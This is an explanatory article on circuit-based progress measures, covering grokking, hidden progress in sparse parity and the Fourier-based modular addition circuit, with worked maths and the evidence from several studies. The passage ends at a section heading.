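# Circuit-based progress measures: detecting what a neural network is learning before its behaviour changes

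## What a progress measure is and how learning can be hidden

A progress measure is a number, computed from a neural network's internals during training, that starts to change before the network's behaviour does. Interest in these measures grew because some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Test results can stay flat for thousands of training steps and then rise sharply. Since 2022, work on small networks has found that a lot often changes inside the network while the results are flat. A circuit-based progress measure tracks one part of this change, the growth of the mechanism that will later carry out the ability. If such measures worked on large models, a developer could detect that a dangerous ability was developing before the model could use it.

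### Training, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. At each training step the network processes a batch of examples, a formula turns its errors into a single number called the loss, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step:

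new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights − η × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η sets the size of the nudge, and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight that doesn't help reduce the loss decays toward zero under this rule. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

Accuracy, the share of examples on which the network's top answer is right, is a coarser score than loss. The probability the network assigns to the right answer can climb from 1 per cent to 30 per cent without changing accuracy, as long as some wrong answer still ranks higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a pass-or-fail test jumps at the pass mark even when the quantity it tests rises smoothly.

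Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or symbols) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Each of its attention heads computes how much weight every token should give to the others, then copies information between tokens accordingly. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's numbers separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the same running total, which the network uses to compute a score for every possible answer.

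A circuit is a set of these components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test whether a circuit does what they think it does by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the computation and seeing what gets worse.

### Grokking and the two meanings of emergence

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known case of late and sudden generalisation in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights (not counting those that encode the tokens) to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49 (twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1). Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, with nothing to mark 5 as the neighbour of 4. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the rest. It reached near-perfect accuracy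 on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the unseen half, it showed little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach near-perfect accuracy.

Power and colleagues called this grokking. The delay was not just an effect of accuracy being a coarse measure. Loss would have shown a gradual improvement, but the loss on the unseen equations got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Of the changes to training they tried, weight decay helped generalisation most, but they left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation could begin. On some tables, the network failed to generalise within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training equations but did not generalise even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

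Grokking is emergence during one training run, but "emergence" also commonly refers to differences between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the definition that academic papers use most. In one example from the 2022 paper, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until the version with 13 billion weights, which did far better than chance. A progress measure follows a single set of weights through training, whereas these versions are separate models, with no half-trained stage between them in which to look for a half-built mechanism. Applying results about one kind of emergence to the other therefore takes further argument,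 and researchers still dispute how many of the jumps across model sizes come from the choice of metric.

### How learning can stay hidden

One reason a curve can stay flat while a network is learning is that one part of a solution can be useless until the other parts exist. For example, nine correct digits of a ten-digit phone number will not reach the right person. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task with this property, called sparse parity. The input is a row of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of a few of them, say x₁ × x₂ × x₃. A guess that multiplies x₁ and x₂ but leaves out x₃ is right only when x₃ is +1, which is half the time, so it is no more accurate than a coin flip. The paper shows that training still gradually increases the weight the network gives to the right bits throughout the plateau.

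A mechanism can also be partly or fully formed without showing in the output, because a competing mechanism outweighs it. A network adds together the scores its components give to each answer. Suppose that on an unseen problem a general circuit gives the right answer 3 points, while the remains of memorisation give an arbitrary wrong answer 5. The output is wrong, as it was the whole time the circuit grew from 0 points to 3. Once weight decay has reduced the 5 points to 2, the output changes to the right answer, though the circuit has not changed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found roughly this order of events in a small transformer that learned modular addition.

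Averaging can also hide learning. If one example in a thousand requires a certain skill, and learning it suddenly cuts the loss on those examples from 5 to 1, the average loss drops by only 0.004, which is too small to notice on a plot. Several hundred such drops at different times add up to a smooth downward curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that ordinary training is full of these small breakthroughs. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, they grouped individual predictions by the shape of their loss curves and recovered the digit positions (units, tens and so on). This grouping did not reveal carrying, because a single prediction can depend on several skills at once. Carrying appeared only when they split each change in loss into contributions from the weights' movement in different directions.

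When averaging hides a gain, testing on the right subset of examples will often reveal it without inspecting the network's internals. When the network has learned only some of a mechanism's parts, or another mechanism masks its effect, ordinary test scores reveal little, and the researcher has to examine the weights or intervene in the computation.

### Two definitions and a recipe

Barak and colleagues first defined the term in this line of work. They defined a progress measure as a single number that depends on the state of training, such as the current weights, and predicts how long the network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues redefined progress measures as metrics that precede the abrupt change, are causally linked to it and vary more smoothly than it does. Their definition requires this causal link instead of a prediction of the time to success, and they wrote that they had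 no general way to predict when the change would happen.

Researchers have developed most circuit-based measures since then in the same way. They train a model until it has the ability, work out which circuit produces it, and define a number that measures the circuit's strength. Then they go back and compute that number at every saved checkpoint.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, offer a compact example. Their transformer, with one layer and one attention head, read 16 numbers and had to output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. In the finished network each output drew on just the inputs it needed. So they defined the measure as the share of all attention that falls on those correct positions:

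attention progress = attention on the correct positions ÷ attention on all positions

The share is calculated from absolute values because attention in this model can be negative. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and was already climbing noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Other measures use ablation. A researcher keeps only the circuit's contribution to the output, or deletes only that contribution, and records the loss at each checkpoint.

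This method is retrospective because researchers must study the finished network to know what to measure earlier in training, and by then the network already has the ability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, judge that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this sense. To make a forecast, researchers need to set a measure and a threshold using earlier runs, then apply them to a run whose outcome nobody has seen.

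### Precedence, cause and prediction

The two definitions together contain three claims about a measure: it changes before the network's behaviour does, it is related to the cause of the behavioural change, and it predicts when that change will happen. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

Precedence is the easiest to establish, because it takes only one run and two curves. It is also weak evidence, because many things happen before a late event. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) found that the network memorised the training set before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, though memorisation is hardly a sign that the general circuit is forming.

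A causal claim requires an intervention. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the first step made the network converge sooner, while multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made it take much longer. They also gave a new network the attention weights and input token encodings from a trained one, then trained only the remaining parts. The plateau almost disappeared. It remained when they transferred only the MLP or only the token encodings, so not just any head start would have removed it. This is good evidence, but only for small models on simple tasks. The intervention must also change the quantity being tested. Sivasankar withdrew a causal claim from an earlier version of the paper because the experiment behind it had never changed the measure.

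Testing whether a measure predicts success requires many runs that succeed at different times, for instance because they start from different random weights. One can then check whether the runs in which the measure rises early also succeed early. In Sivasankar's experiments, the measure often rose before grokking, but its timing was only weakly related to the timing of grokking across runs. A measure could also predict grokking without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm, and that would be enough for a warning system.

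### Lead time, false alarms and rank correlation

Scoring a prediction takes some vocabulary, which Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets out with care. The event is the moment at which the model first meets a fixed standard of behaviour. The alarm is the moment at which the forecasting rule fires, typically when the measure crosses a threshold. Lead time is the number of training steps from alarm to event:

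lead time = step of the event − step of the alarm

An alarm after the event gets no credit, and a run that has the event but no alarm counts as a miss. A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the ability never appears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs that have one. Estimating that rate requires failed runs, such as the one where Power's network only memorised the cubic table. Howe deliberately trained some failures, using data or architectures that made the ability impossible to learn.

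An alarm that gives earlier warning also tends to give more false alarms, so its lead time means little without its false-alarm rate. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) describes an alarm for grokking that fires when a simple model of the network's recent training no longer fits well. The alarm uses the network's outputs, so it is not a circuit-based measure, but the trade-off is the same. With a low threshold, it fired in all five test runs that grokked, a median of 1,774 steps ahead, but also in 11 of the 12 runs that did not. A threshold four times as high cut the false alarms to 3 of 12, but caught only two of the five runs that grokked.

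Rank correlation describes how well a measure puts runs in order. Number the runs from earliest to latest alarm, number them again from earliest to latest event, and compare the two lists. If d is the difference between a run's two positions and n is the number of runs, then without ties Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four runs differ only in that the last two runs have swapped places, the squared rank differences (d²) sum to 2 and ρ is 0.8. For Sivasankar's measure and grokking, ρ was 0.18.

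Because ρ depends only on order, it can be high even for an alarm that comes too late to be useful. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed and recorded when each one learned induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. One alarm tracked an attention head that forms earlier and supplies information induction needs, and another tracked the training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. Both had a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps for the attention head but only 50 for the loss, which crossed its threshold when the change was already under way.

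## Sparse parity, where hidden progress can be proved

For most tasks, we know only from experiments that a network makes progress during a plateau. Sparse parity is simple enough that researchers can also calculate how training changes individual weights. Barak and colleagues proved that, in an idealised network, the important weights grow throughout a long period in which the error hardly changes. They chose the task partly because computer scientists already knew roughly how much computation a method like gradient descent needs to solve it.

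### Why a partly correct guess earns nothing

In the (n, k)-sparse parity task, each input is a string of n random bits, x₁ to xₙ, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A hidden set S contains k of the n positions, and the label is the product of the bits at those positions:

y = product of xᵢ over all i in S

The label is therefore +1 when an even number of the relevant bits are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. The other n − k bits have no effect. A network has to work out S from labelled examples. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

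Any wrong set of bits predicts the label no better than a coin flip, even if it leaves out only one relevant bit. Multiplying the guessed product by the true one cancels the bits they share and leaves at least one random bit, so the two products agree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that tests sets by their accuracy therefore can't tell when it is close to the right one.

The examples do contain enough information. Each one rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples would usually leave only the right one out of 19,600. The hard part is the computation. Theorists measure it with the statistical query model, in which a learner cannot look at single examples and can only ask for averages, such as the average of y × x₁ × x₂. Each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Because different parities are uncorrelated, one question can tell the learner about only a small share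 of the candidate sets, on the order of 1/τ² of them. The number of questions T must therefore satisfy

T ÷ τ² ≥ constant × nᵏ

For a fixed tolerance, that means roughly nᵏ questions, which is hardly better than trying every set. A gradient is also an average over examples, so the same limit applies to gradient descent unless its gradients are extremely precise.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, is a shortcut outside this model. It finds S quickly from about n examples if every label is correct, but fails when some are wrong. Barak and colleagues' networks still learned the relevant bits with 49 per cent of the training labels flipped, so they were not doing anything like Gaussian elimination.

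### Plateaus that do not look like random search

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on small versions of the task, with n up to 30 and k from 2 to 4. The networks included MLPs with 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with unusual response curves, such as a sine wave, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. The researchers also varied the loss function, the distribution of starting weights and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of the four learning rates tried. Transformers also learned the task, but less reliably, and they needed batches of at least 16. Every step used new examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise.

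Almost all of these networks showed a long plateau near 50 per cent error and then a sudden drop. The exceptions were MLPs with 100 or 1,000 neurons that raise their input to the power k, whose error fell steadily from the start when batches were large. The plateau therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none succeed within the first hundredth of the average time. If the plateau occurred because the weights were wandering at random until they happened upon the answer, success would be equally likely at every step, and about 1 per cent of the runs, or around 10,000, would have succeeded that early.

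The timing also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs from the same starting weights had similar loss curves even when they were trained on different random examples, while runs from different starting weights finished at quite different times.

Random search should also speed up in proportion to the number of neurons. The researchers tried widths from 1 neuron to 3 million, with 1,000 runs at each, and found that the time to success levelled off. Beyond a certain width, extra neurons mainly reduced the number of unusually slow runs. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on the benefits of size and describes extra neurons as parallel searches for the relevant bits. The two accounts are compatible if width helps only up to a point.

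### What the first gradient contains

To see how gradient descent can find S at all, it helps to write functions of bits as sums of parities. One can do this for any function f, in exactly one way, and the weights in the sum are its Fourier coefficients. The coefficient on a set T is

f̂(T) = average over all inputs of f(x) × (product of xᵢ over all i in T)

The Fourier coefficient of f on a set of bits T measures how strongly f correlates with the parity of T, and its order is the number of bits in T. For example, the majority function outputs whichever sign most of its bits have. For three bits, it equals ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. On the input (+1, +1, −1), this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which matches the majority sign.

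Majority matters here because of the ReLU, the most common type of artificial neuron. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. If all its weights start at 1 and n is odd, the neuron is initially active exactly when most of the bits are +1.

Take the loss to be −y × output, which is low when the output agrees with the label. Changing wᵢ affects the output only when the neuron is active, so

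gradient for wᵢ = −average of (y × xᵢ × active), where active = ½ + ½ × majority(x)

Let n = 5 and S = {1, 2}, so that y = x₁x₂. For the relevant bit x₁, y × x₁ is x₂, because x₁ × x₁ is always 1. For the irrelevant bit x₃, y × x₃ is x₁x₂x₃. Both products average to zero over all inputs, so the constant ½ contributes nothing. The remaining term is −½ times a Fourier coefficient of majority, and that coefficient is order 1 for the relevant bits and order 3 for the irrelevant ones.

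Both coefficients follow from counting cases. A single bit decides the majority of five only when the other four tie, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, and is otherwise unrelated to the result. The order-1 coefficient is therefore 6/16 = 0.375. For order 3, the three bits all agree a quarter of the time, and their product then always equals the majority. Otherwise they split two to one, and their product has the sign of the odd one out. The majority matches the pair in three out of four of these cases, so the product times the majority averages −½. The coefficient is ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ½ = −0.125.

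| | Relevant bits (1 and 2) | Irrelevant bits (3, 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of majority | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Gradient | −0.1875 | +0.0625 |
| Weight after one step of size 1 | 1.1875 | 0.9375 |

Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so a single step raises the relevant weights and lowers the others. After that step, anyone could identify S from the weights.

The same thing happens for larger even k. The gradient for a relevant bit depends on the coefficient for S without that bit, and the gradient for an irrelevant bit depends on the coefficient for S with that bit added. Barak and colleagues say that a function has a Fourier gap of γ at S if every coefficient of the first kind is larger in size than every coefficient of the second kind by at least γ. In the example, majority has a gap of 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25. For odd k, these coefficients all have even order,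 and majority's even-order coefficients are zero, so the neuron needs a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, to get any signal.

The gap shrinks quickly as the problem grows, roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2). The random error in an average over B examples shrinks only as 1/√B, so detecting the gap takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Training can be slow without being random because each batch contains a faint signal about the right bits, which accumulates over many batches.

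### Why accuracy does not show it yet

In the five-bit example, the neuron is active on the same 16 of the 32 inputs before and after the step. Its output is never negative, so on those inputs it can only predict +1, which is right for half of them. Its accuracy is still at chance after the step, although its weights identify S perfectly.

A single ReLU neuron cannot compute a parity, so a network needs several with different biases and a second layer that combines them. Each neuron must also respond mainly to the relevant bits. When n is large, the many irrelevant weights together affect a neuron's output more than the few relevant ones do, until the difference in size between the two groups has grown. Barak and colleagues' plots of individual weights show that the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

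They used this mechanism to prove that an MLP can learn sparse parity. The proof divides training into two stages. The first is a single step on an enormous batch, with weight decay so strong that it erases the starting weights and leaves only the gradient. In the second, the first layer stays fixed and only the second layer trains, which is a much easier problem with known guarantees. The proof requires an even k and special starting weights, each +1 or −1, in pairs of neurons whose outputs cancel. It also requires batches of at least the order of nᵏ examples, which is nearly a million for n = 31 and k = 4, whereas the experiments worked even with batches of one. With such a large batch, the right bits stand out after a single step, so the theorem confirms how an MLP can find S but does not describe a long plateau.

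Later theory has somewhat reduced the training required. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a two-layer network can learn the task in about k log n steps if each update uses only the sign of the gradient, though each batch must still contain about n^(k−1) examples.

### A network with a provable plateau

To prove that a plateau occurs, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler design, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the input into k blocks of m bits, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums. They assumed that each block contains exactly one relevant bit.

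Multiplying out the blocks gives a long sum of parities, one for every way of picking one bit from each block. Only one of these parities is correlated with the label, namely the one that picks every relevant bit. Its coefficient is v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ, where vᵢ is the weight on the relevant bit in block i. The average gradient is therefore zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight obeys

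growth rate of vᵢ = product of the other relevant weights

Growth is slow while the weights are small and speeds up as they rise together. If k = 3 and the relevant weights start at 1, each weight v grows at the rate v², so v = 1 ÷ (1 − t). The weight doubles by t = 0.5, reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and becomes infinite at t = 1.

The error lags behind for two reasons. In each block, the relevant weight competes with the sum of m − 1 irrelevant bits, whose typical size is about √m. The network also multiplies the blocks' signs together, so one wrong sign flips the answer. If each block's sum has the right sign with probability ½ + q/2, the error is ½ − ½qᵏ. For k = 3, a q of 0.1 reduces the error only from 50% to 49.95%. The figures below assume 1,000 bits per block, irrelevant weights of +1 or −1 and a normal approximation for their sum.

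| Time t | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.2% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 44.7% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2% |

The error falls below 49 per cent at about t = 0.91, by which time the relevant weights have grown elevenfold. Barak and colleagues' theorem is the general version. If T(e) is the time at which the error first falls to e, then for k of at least 3

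T(0.49) ÷ T(0) ≥ 1 − O(m^(1−k/2))

The last term shrinks as the blocks get longer, like 1/√m for k = 3 and 1/m for k = 4. With long inputs, nearly all of training passes before the network is one percentage point better than chance.

The theorem applies to gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and exact average gradients. It also assumes that the loss is −y × output and that the product of the relevant starting weights is positive, as it is for half of random starts. A second theorem covers ordinary training with batches of any size, even a single example, and guarantees success within about m^(2k−1) steps if the learning rate adapts in a particular way. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), researchers have since proved hidden progress in a few other settings, including regression problems in which one network learns to imitate another.

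### Measuring progress in ordinary networks

In a disjoint-PolyNet, the relevant weights are a progress measure. For other networks, Barak and colleagues tried two measures. The first was the Fourier gap, recomputed during training. In ten runs of a single sine-wave neuron, it was positive at the start and then grew, which their theory does not explain. Computing it requires knowing S and averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs, so it is practical only for small problems with a known answer.

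The second measure requires neither. It is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = largest value of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)| over all i

Each weight takes a random walk because batches are random, but the relevant weights also drift in a consistent direction. Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, t, while random spread grows only as √t. If each step is ±1 at random with an average drift of 0.05, after 100 steps the drift is 5 and the random spread is 10. After 10,000 steps, the drift is 500 and the spread is 100.

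A random walk would also make ρ rise, so a rise proves little by itself. Barak and colleagues therefore also trained on noise, where there was nothing to learn, and ρ followed a visibly different course. On parity data, ρ kept rising through the plateau.

This is good evidence against random search, but they did not test how accurately ρ predicts when a given run will succeed. They also acknowledge that their definition of a progress measure is easy to satisfy. If an algorithm tries every possible set in a fixed order, the number of steps taken qualifies, because it predicts the time remaining. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) also points out that weights approaching a solution do not show that the network is already computing useful intermediate results.

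### Learning from a half-trained network

If a half-trained network contains information about S, another network might be able to use it. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Their teacher had 50,000 neurons and their student had 100. The task had 100 bits, of which 6 were relevant.

The teacher's accuracy jumped after about 10 million steps. The researchers saved checkpoints at the beginning, middle and end of the jump (9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps). Each student trained on one checkpoint for a million steps and then on the finished teacher. Only the student that used the middle checkpoint reached 100 per cent accuracy.

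The teacher's mistakes explain this. Correct parity labels are uncorrelated with any single bit, so a perfect teacher helps no more than the labels themselves. During the jump, however, the teacher's answers were correlated with each of the six relevant bits, and much less with the other 94. A student can easily learn these single-bit correlations, which faded as the teacher improved.

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that learning from checkpoints can take far fewer examples than learning from the labels. For a fixed target error, a student that learns from one suitable intermediate checkpoint and then the final one needs on the order of 2ᵏn² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning from the labels takes at least on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For their task, n² is 10,000 and n^(k−1) is 10 billion. The proof assumes large batches, while the experiments used batches of one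 example.

Unlike a plot of weights, the experiment shows that the information in a partly trained network can help another network learn. It is less relevant to early warning, because the useful checkpoint came from the middle of the jump, when the teacher's accuracy was already rising. The checkpoint from the beginning of the jump did not help enough.

### Grokking on small parity datasets

Sparse parity can also produce grokking when training examples are limited. Barak and colleagues trained a 100-neuron MLP on datasets of different sizes. Training and test accuracy rose together when there were plenty of examples, and the network never generalised when there were very few. With an intermediate number, it fitted the training set first and generalised much later. Weight decay allowed it to generalise from fewer examples, but too much prevented it from learning anything. Grokking also depends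 on other details of training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that used the whole training set at every step learned a task with 20 bits, 3 of them relevant, without any delay.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the circuit that takes over when a network groks parity. They trained a network with 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples of the (40, 3) task. At each checkpoint, they removed as many of the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as they could without changing any prediction, then counted those left. The count fell sharply when the network generalised. In five runs, the final subnetwork had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Giving each combination of three bits its own neuron takes eight neurons, and the researchers also found a way to compute the parity with six. They suspect that the networks used something similar.

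The neuron count is disappointing as an early warning because it changed at the same time as the test loss, though it can be computed from training data alone. The weights of the neurons that ended up in the final subnetwork looked like those of other neurons until slightly before the transition, then grew rapidly, but identifying those neurons requires the finished network. The overall size of the weights may give an earlier, though cruder, signal. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), the parity runs that generalised faster were those in which it decreased early.

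*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) used a different measurement on the same (40, 3) task and found more activity during the plateau. It separated the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into an answer, from everything before it. Across several grokking tasks, including this one, the representation improved gradually before test accuracy rose, while the final layer remained fitted to the training examples. Whether a plateau seems quiet therefore depends partly on what one measures. For example, a neuron's total weight can stay about the same while the pattern of its weights improves.

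The measures can also fail on a closely related task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. In the four runs they examined, weight movement levelled off early in training and stayed nearly flat for the rest of the plateau. The share of the last hidden layer's activity that encoded the correct rule stayed near zero and rose only when the test loss fell. They measured the movement of all the weights together, rather than that of the weight that had moved furthest. The networks also had a fixed training set, and memorising it probably accounts for much of the early movement.

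Lin and Wang found an earlier signal by intervening in training. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it and waited to see when the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect on the timing. Later, with test accuracy still at chance, the network generalised sooner the more they had raised the weight decay, and later the more they had lowered it. The same pattern appeared on sparse parity with 50 bits, 3 of them relevant, although they tested only 24 runs there, chosen from 508 because they grokked late and cleanly. The method cannot give early warning in its present form, because it took almost 90,000 additional training runs on sparse parity alone and each result comes in only after the network has generalised.

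## Modular addition, tracked through its reverse-engineered algorithm

Researchers know which weights to watch in sparse parity because they chose the relevant bits. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues first had to work out the algorithm inside a small transformer that had grokked the task.

### The task and the network

The network had to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Its input was three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and it scored each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

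The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. Weight decay was set to 1, which at a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent per step. Training lasted 40,000 epochs. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent, while accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. All five runs, which differed only in random seed, grokked.

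### Adding numbers by adding angles

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each number has an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Sums above 112 wrap round automatically because a full turn leads back to 0.

The numbers can also go round the circle k times instead of once. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The algorithm represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It has four steps:

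1. The embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of wₖa and wₖb for a few values of k.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute
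   cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)
4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, and the total is the score for c.

The cosine in step 3 is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Step 2 is the hard step for a network because it multiplies one input by another. Step 1 only looks up numbers, and steps 3 and 4 are weighted sums, since cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are fixed numbers for each answer.

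For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2. The table lists the score of each possible answer by its distance from the correct one.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
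| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, which is a small margin. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and cancel elsewhere.

Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel when added. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, so more frequencies are needed to separate it from the right answer. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' network used, weighted equally, the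 answer that is off by 16 scores 2.6 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

### Finding the waves

To look for such waves in a network, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform. It writes any list of 113 numbers, f(0) to f(112), as a constant plus waves of different frequencies, and there is exactly one way to do this. The idea is the same as splitting a function of bits into parities, with waves in place of the parities. The strength of frequency k in the list comes from two sums:

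cosine part = (2/113) × sum of f(x) × cos(wₖx) over all x

sine part = (2/113) × sum of f(x) × sin(wₖx) over all x

strength = √(cosine part² + sine part²)

Only frequencies 1 to 56 are distinct, because frequency 113 − k gives the same cosine as frequency k at whole numbers. A list that follows a single wave has all its strength at one frequency, while a list that is 1 at a single number and 0 everywhere else has equal strength at all 56. For a quantity that depends on both a and b, such as the score of one answer, the transform uses products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

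### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

In the trained network's embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had noticeable strength. Later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues called the key frequencies.

The weights that turn the MLP's neurons into scores had the same structure. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced these weights with an error below 0.55 per cent of their overall size. The researchers then checked what the neurons supplied along each of the ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

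44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b)

The identity in step 2 requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these nearly meet that condition. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

The final scores also fitted the algorithm. The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 input pairs, about 1.4 million in total. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), each with one adjustable coefficient, explained 95 per cent of their variance.

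For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of waves of just one frequency and the products of those waves explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

The attention heads did part of the multiplication. Each head's attention to a was close to ½ plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. A head multiplies its attention by the information it copies, so when both are waves, the result contains products of waves. Two heads produced products this way. The other two seemed mainly to strengthen the embedding, and the MLP produced further products.

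A good fit does not prove that the network depends on the waves, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, deleting the proposed circuit in some and everything else in others.

| Change to the finished network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

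Without the ten directions, the network did worse than a uniform guess over the answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Deleting any one key frequency from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it at all. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise.

Together, the fits and ablations make this one of the best-supported accounts of what a trained network computes. However, the lead researcher noted in a later self-review that some details of even this small model remained unexplained. The self-review is attached to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the project.

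### Turning the algorithm into measures

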